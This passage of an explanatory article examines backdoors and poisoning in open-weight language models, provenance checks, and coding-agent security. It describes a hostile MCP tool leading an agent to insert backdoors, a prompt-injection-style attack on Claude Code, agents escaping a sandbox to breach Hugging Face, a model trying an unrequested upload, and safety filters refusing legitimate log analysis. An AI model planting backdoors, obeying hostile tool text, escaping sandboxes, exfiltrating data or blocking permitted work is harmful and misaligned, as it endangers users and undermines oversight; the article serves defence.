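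Later results were less one-sided. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June. The assessment covers the model's capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but it has no section on planted backdoors, and a good score on hijacking is little evidence of whether a model has one.

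### What provenance could add

If nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a model's finished weights, the alternative is to check where the weights came from. A model's provenance is a checkable record of who made it, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since.

When a Hacker News reader asked what would help besides trusted models and sources, Shankar called it a good question "that I don't have a good answer to" and could suggest only trusting the data and the provider. Another user, dijksterhuis, proposed that makers sign their weights and publish instructions for repeating the training, but thought such measures could only reduce the risk. Imustaskforhelp also wanted the training data published, with archived links to the web pages so that people could check them. A fourth user, beeflet, thought this kind of openness would be "the only way to confirm the model isn't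 hijacked".

To sign a model, its maker runs the files through a hash function, which turns each one into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The maker then signs the fingerprints with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A fingerprint alone protects less, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the fingerprint posted beside it.

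Tools for this already exist. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software in April 2025. It signs a list of fingerprints of all of a model's files, so it should also expose an added script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter.

If Alibaba signed Qwen2.5-Coder, BadSeek would fail a check against Alibaba's signature. But Shankar could sign BadSeek himself, and that valid signature would prove only that the model came from him. This matters because many people want an altered copy, such as a fine-tuned or compressed one, and they have to trust everyone who has worked on it. They also have to know whose signature to look for, and people fooled by the fake Privacy Filter may not have checked that.

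**Published data.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Fully open models include OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Hacker News user a2128 objected that copyright law makes it impossible or too risky for a company to publish all its training data. OLMo and Apertus show that at least research institutes can publish theirs, but most makers of popular models don't.

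Publishing the data doesn't mean that anyone will spot the poison, and dijksterhuis warned that people can't always see the difference between poisoned data and clean data. Anthropic's experiment gives an idea of how much reviewers would have to read. Its largest model trained on 20 tokens for each of its 13 billion weights, and the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total:

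(20 × 13,000,000,000) / 420,000 ≈ 620,000

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer who read a thousand a day would need about 620 days, on average, to find one. Software can search much faster, but someone has to specify what to look for. Published data would probably be more useful once someone had a suspect trigger, perhaps from one of the weight-scanning tools, and could search for documents containing it.

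If a maker publishes its data and code, others can in principle repeat the training and check whether they get the same weights. A match would show that the maker did no secret training.

One objection was that few people have the hardware. a2128 thought that an attempt would cost millions and probably fail because of differences in hardware, software updates and machines that break down partway through. Part of the trouble is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they split up sums in different ways, and the small differences grow over a long training run.

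In 2024, Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford trained models to identical weights on three kinds of Nvidia processor by controlling how each one rounded. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, less than a thousandth of the size of R1. For bigger models, repeating only part of the training may be more realistic. OLMo's makers release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training, so an auditor could start from one checkpoint and try to reproduce the next. The final fine-tuning would be a sensible place to start, since it takes relatively little computing to repeat and is a convenient time to add a backdoor.

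Here is how each remedy would do against the four routes, assuming that somebody actually carries out the check:

| How the backdoor gets in | Signature | Published data | Repeatable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker plants it | No. The maker signs the backdoored weights | Only if the poison is in the published data and someone recognises it | Yes, if the maker left the backdoor out of the published data and code |
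| An outsider poisons the training data | No | Possibly, but it's hard to find | No. Repeating the training repeats the poison |
| A third party publishes an altered copy | Yes, if the user checks for the original maker's signature | No. The data describe the original model | Yes, but a signature is far cheaper |
| An intruder swaps files on the hosting site | Yes, unless the intruder also has the maker's signing key | No | Yes, but a signature is far cheaper |

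Signatures take little effort and deal fairly well with altered copies and breaches, so makers have little excuse for not using them. Poisoned data is the hardest case, because an honest maker could sign the model, publish everything and let others repeat the training without anyone noticing a problem. Together, these three steps would at least make a backdoor riskier for a dishonest maker, who could hide it only in the published data and code. The evidence would remain there for anyone who later worked out what to search for.

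### The comparison with closed models

Closed models are harder for outsiders to check than open-weight models. Outsiders can't examine the weights, so they can't use any of the tools that read weights or compare them with a base model. They also can't tell whether the company has changed the model since last week. On Hacker News, redeux imagined a company serving a tainted model to one particular organisation. With an open-weight model, two users can compare fingerprints to confirm that they have the same file.

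Closed models have advantages too. Customers who use a model directly through its maker don't have to worry about copies altered by strangers, and the maker can fix a fault for everyone at once. A large company also has a reputation to lose and customers who can sue it. But these are reasons to trust the provider, and in Shankar's NSA scenario, big technology companies secretly cooperate with the attacker.

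Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate its July breach. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in them from leaving the company. It advised others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident".

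That's good advice, but vetting is difficult. A model that reads a company's security logs would be an attractive place for a backdoor, and BadSeek's phishing filter shows how a backdoor could make a model overlook a particular attacker. Hugging Face reported no sign of such a backdoor in GLM-5.2.

### Washington's response in 2026

As of October 2026, the US government hadn't imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Much of the official concern was about copying. In September, the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China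 is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Government testing has been patchy. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, put Chinese models at 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in August. Two House committees investigated how American companies were using them and reported in November. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used customised Qwen models on US servers, including for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. The committees accepted that hosting the models on American servers makes user data much less likely to end up in China.

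In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) raised concerns about Chinese models themselves, comparing them to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid billions of dollars to replace. They found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is close to Shankar's argument. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all the evidence behind it.

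One group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The committees' chairmen acknowledged that this is harder for models than for Huawei's radios, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

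## Caution when models write and run code

A company that can't check a model's weights or trace its origin can still limit what the model is able to do. These limits matter most with coding agents, programs that let a language model edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. An agent may run code seconds after writing it, while code suggested by a chatbot does nothing until a person copies it somewhere.

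As Gold explained in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* (2026), the agent sends the user's request and files to the model, gets back code and commands, and runs them on the user's computer. Whoever controls the model can run almost anything there. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, concluded that people should use a model in an agent only if they would also be willing to run arbitrary code from its maker. He doesn't trust any maker of open-weight models that far, but he trusts Anthropic and OpenAI not to be deliberately malicious because he thinks self-interest and the US legal system would deter them.

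### The code-review argument

Shankar expected some readers to reply that they would catch malicious code in code review, when another programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. He gave two answers in his essay.

Code review may come too late to prevent an attack, because developers usually run new code on their own machines or in a test environment before they ask anyone to read it. Code that steals a password can do so the first time it runs. In the *Show HN* thread, a user named hansvm pointed out that popular editor plugins run a project's tests automatically, so an attacker could take over a developer's machine before the developer had time to look at the code. Shankar agreed, and mentioned the "YOLO mode" in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which lets the agent write code and run commands without asking. In February 2025, he said this mode was "getting very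 popular".

His other answer was that a reviewer may not recognise the backdoor. BadSeek's script tag is fairly conspicuous, but Shankar noted that a backdoor could be as small as one wrong character in a package's name, though he didn't build this version. Projects download packages of ready-made code from public registries. If an attacker has registered a package under the misspelt name, the project will install the attacker's code, and the reviewer will see only a line that looks almost right. Some packages also run code during installation, so an agent that installs its own packages could run the attacker's code before the review starts.

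### Generated code and third-party packages

The Hacker News user fny wrote that third-party packages pose a "far, far greater" risk than the one Shankar was worried about, because people who use language models are at least "somewhat forced to audit code" before they paste it in.

The claim about packages holds up well. In September, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, passed on a warning from the team behind the Rust programming language's package registry. Attackers were inviting owners of popular packages to video calls about jobs or contracts, then getting them to install malware so they could publish more from the owners' accounts. The trick had already worked in August. Since nobody has documented a planted backdoor in a popular model, packages are the more common danger.

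fny's claim about careful reading described someone who copies code out of a chat window, and it is much less convincing for coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

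Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, in which an automated classifier approves or blocks each action, so it had a reason to show that people do this badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and approving a command is different from reading finished code. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, so they do read some things. Still, some teams no longer read the code at all. Willison wrote about one at StrongDM that builds "serious software without even looking at the code".

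The two dangers also overlap, because agents choose packages. A model with a backdoor in its weights could be trained to misspell a package name, so that the agent installs a malicious package. Willison suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release, so that someone else might spot an attack first. During an Anthropic security test that was mistakenly connected to the internet, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the main Python registry. According to Willison, automated scanners removed it an hour later, but 15 real systems had already run it. A short wait would have protected them all, but it would not help someone whose agent installs a misspelt package that has sat in the registry unnoticed for months.

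### A hostile tool and an unmodified model

In April 2025, Shankar published *Everything Wrong with MCP*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools such as a calendar, a database or a web browser. Anyone can write a tool, and the assistant shows the model each tool's name and description to indicate what the tool does. Shankar called himself a fan of MCP and used it daily, but one of his main worries was that assistants often treat these descriptions as part of the system prompt, which gives a stranger's text a lot of authority over the model.

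To demonstrate this, he made a tool that caused Cursor's agent to silently add backdoors to its code, much like BadSeek's but "by using only MCP", without changing the model's weights. The similar result makes sense, since BadSeek's altered first layer imitates an extra line in the system prompt and the hostile tool supplies one. He gave no success rate for either attack.

An agent with trusted weights can still be compromised through its tools. Checking the model's signature or scanning its weights wouldn't reveal a malicious tool. Such a tool is in one way easier to detect than tampered weights, because anyone who looks at the full prompt can read its instructions. But its owner can change the description after the user has approved it. A legitimate tool can also pass on malicious text. Shankar imagined an attacker who opens an account with a company and fills in one field with instructions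 disguised as a database error. A developer's agent later looks up the account and follows the instructions. He thought this was possible but difficult.

MCP also had no way to mark some tools as riskier than others. Someone who has approved many harmless requests may approve deleting files just as automatically. In the Hacker News thread *Everything wrong with MCP* (2025), one reader objected that the specification already recommended everything Shankar wanted. Shankar replied that recommending something isn't the same as enforcing it, and that he had written about what he saw people doing.

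Defences against hidden instructions, or prompt injection, have improved since then. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. In August 2026, though, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. According to Willison's summary, Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran an innocent-looking program, which loaded a malicious file from the same archive. A reader correctly pointed out that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed a hidden instruction. The attack could still harm someone using an unmodified model from a well-known company.

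### How Shankar works with agents

In *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature*, published in November 2025, Shankar wrote that he ran Claude Code several times a week for hobby projects, often with the permission prompts off. But he ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, which he could delete and replace if the agent damaged it.

Shankar's team at work had more checks. A script stopped the agent from committing a change to the project's history until all the tests had passed. The company regularly reviewed background agents' logs for common mistakes, and two people had to approve any change an AI initiated. Shankar also occasionally reviewed the commands he allowed Claude to run without asking. By then he had replaced most of his MCP tools with simple command-line programs, mainly because the programs worked better.

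Shankar's advice was mostly about getting good code out of Claude Code, which normally uses Anthropic's closed models. He didn't present it as a remedy for backdoored weights. Some of the habits would still help against a backdoor, but one that leaves the program working will pass the tests. Running the tests also means running the new code before any reviewer sees it, which is the moment his essay had warned about. He also wrote that he aimed to "shoot and forget", judging the agent by its finished change and not by how it got there. That relies heavily on review, which he had doubted nine months earlier.

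### Isolation and network limits

A virtual machine is one kind of sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the harm a program can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox for agents needs both file isolation, which restricts the agent to certain folders, and network isolation, which restricts it to approved servers. Without network isolation, an agent controlled by an attacker could send out any secret keys it can read. Without file isolation, it could change the system around it, escape from the sandbox and gain network access.

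By October 2026, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) calls sandboxes "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement".

Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes three prototypes he released that November, which should make it safer to try local models. The agent runs on the user's computer as usual but sends its commands to a simulated Linux machine, which can access only the folders the user shares and the sites the user lists. When a command needs a secret key for an online service, a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request, so the agent never sees it.

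Willison's reason for the project was his concern that smaller models make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Backdoored weights weren't his reason, but he describes a sandbox as protection "that doesn't depend on any model's judgment", so it should work just as well when the model is malicious.

The month before, the Canadian company Cohere had tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba with more than three million downloads, in a sandbox (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malware, but the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside network access. On an ordinary laptop, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached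 the foreign server before anyone noticed".

Cohere, which sells competing models, admitted that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) adds that it occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, that the same prompt gave a normal answer the next time, and that outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely than espionage. They are probably right, since a test string would be of little use to a spy. The network limit worked even though no one had established whether the behaviour was deliberate.

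Sandboxes can fail at the connections people allow through them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped from their own sandbox. According to Willison, they used a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with packages, one of the few connections they were allowed. A long list of approved sites creates a similar risk, because it restricts where data can go but not what the data contains.

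### Following one script tag

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a login page, and the agent uses a model like BadSeek. The model adds a tag that loads a script from the attacker's site.

| Moment | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the page | The tag enters the project folder | Usually nothing, because the agent needs to edit this folder |
| The agent tests the page in the sandbox | The test browser requests the script | Network limits, unless the attacker's site is on the approved list. If the script does load, isolation limits what it can reach |
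| The developer previews the page outside the sandbox | The developer's browser requests the script | Neither of those limits, because this browser is outside the sandbox |
| Colleagues review the change | They see the tag among the other lines | A reviewer who questions the unfamiliar site |
| The page goes live | Visitors' browsers request the script | Only protection on the website itself |

Blocking the request doesn't remove the tag. The page will probably work without the script, so the tests pass and the tag reaches review. But Willison's sandbox logs network requests, and a developer who reads the log may see that a simple login page tried to contact an unfamiliar site. That may be the best chance to catch the backdoor early. Claude Code's auto mode would be less likely to help, because it mainly looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment,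 and adding a line to a project file is none of these.

Reviewers should reject any script from a site that the team didn't choose, even if the script looks harmless, because an attacker can replace it once the page is live.

If they approve it and the company deploys the page, the developer's sandbox can't protect visitors, and the script could read the passwords they type into the form. The website can still give browsers a content security policy, which lists the sites that scripts may come from. This should block the tag even if everybody has missed it, but the protection depends on which sites are listed. ChatGPT's policy included YouTube, and Willison describes how the security firm Parameter Labs used YouTube to get its own script past the policy. An agent that can edit the website's code may also be able to edit the policy, so a person should control the policy file.

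A misspelt package could get past even a good policy, because its code can become part of the website's own program, leaving no outside address in the page for the browser to block.
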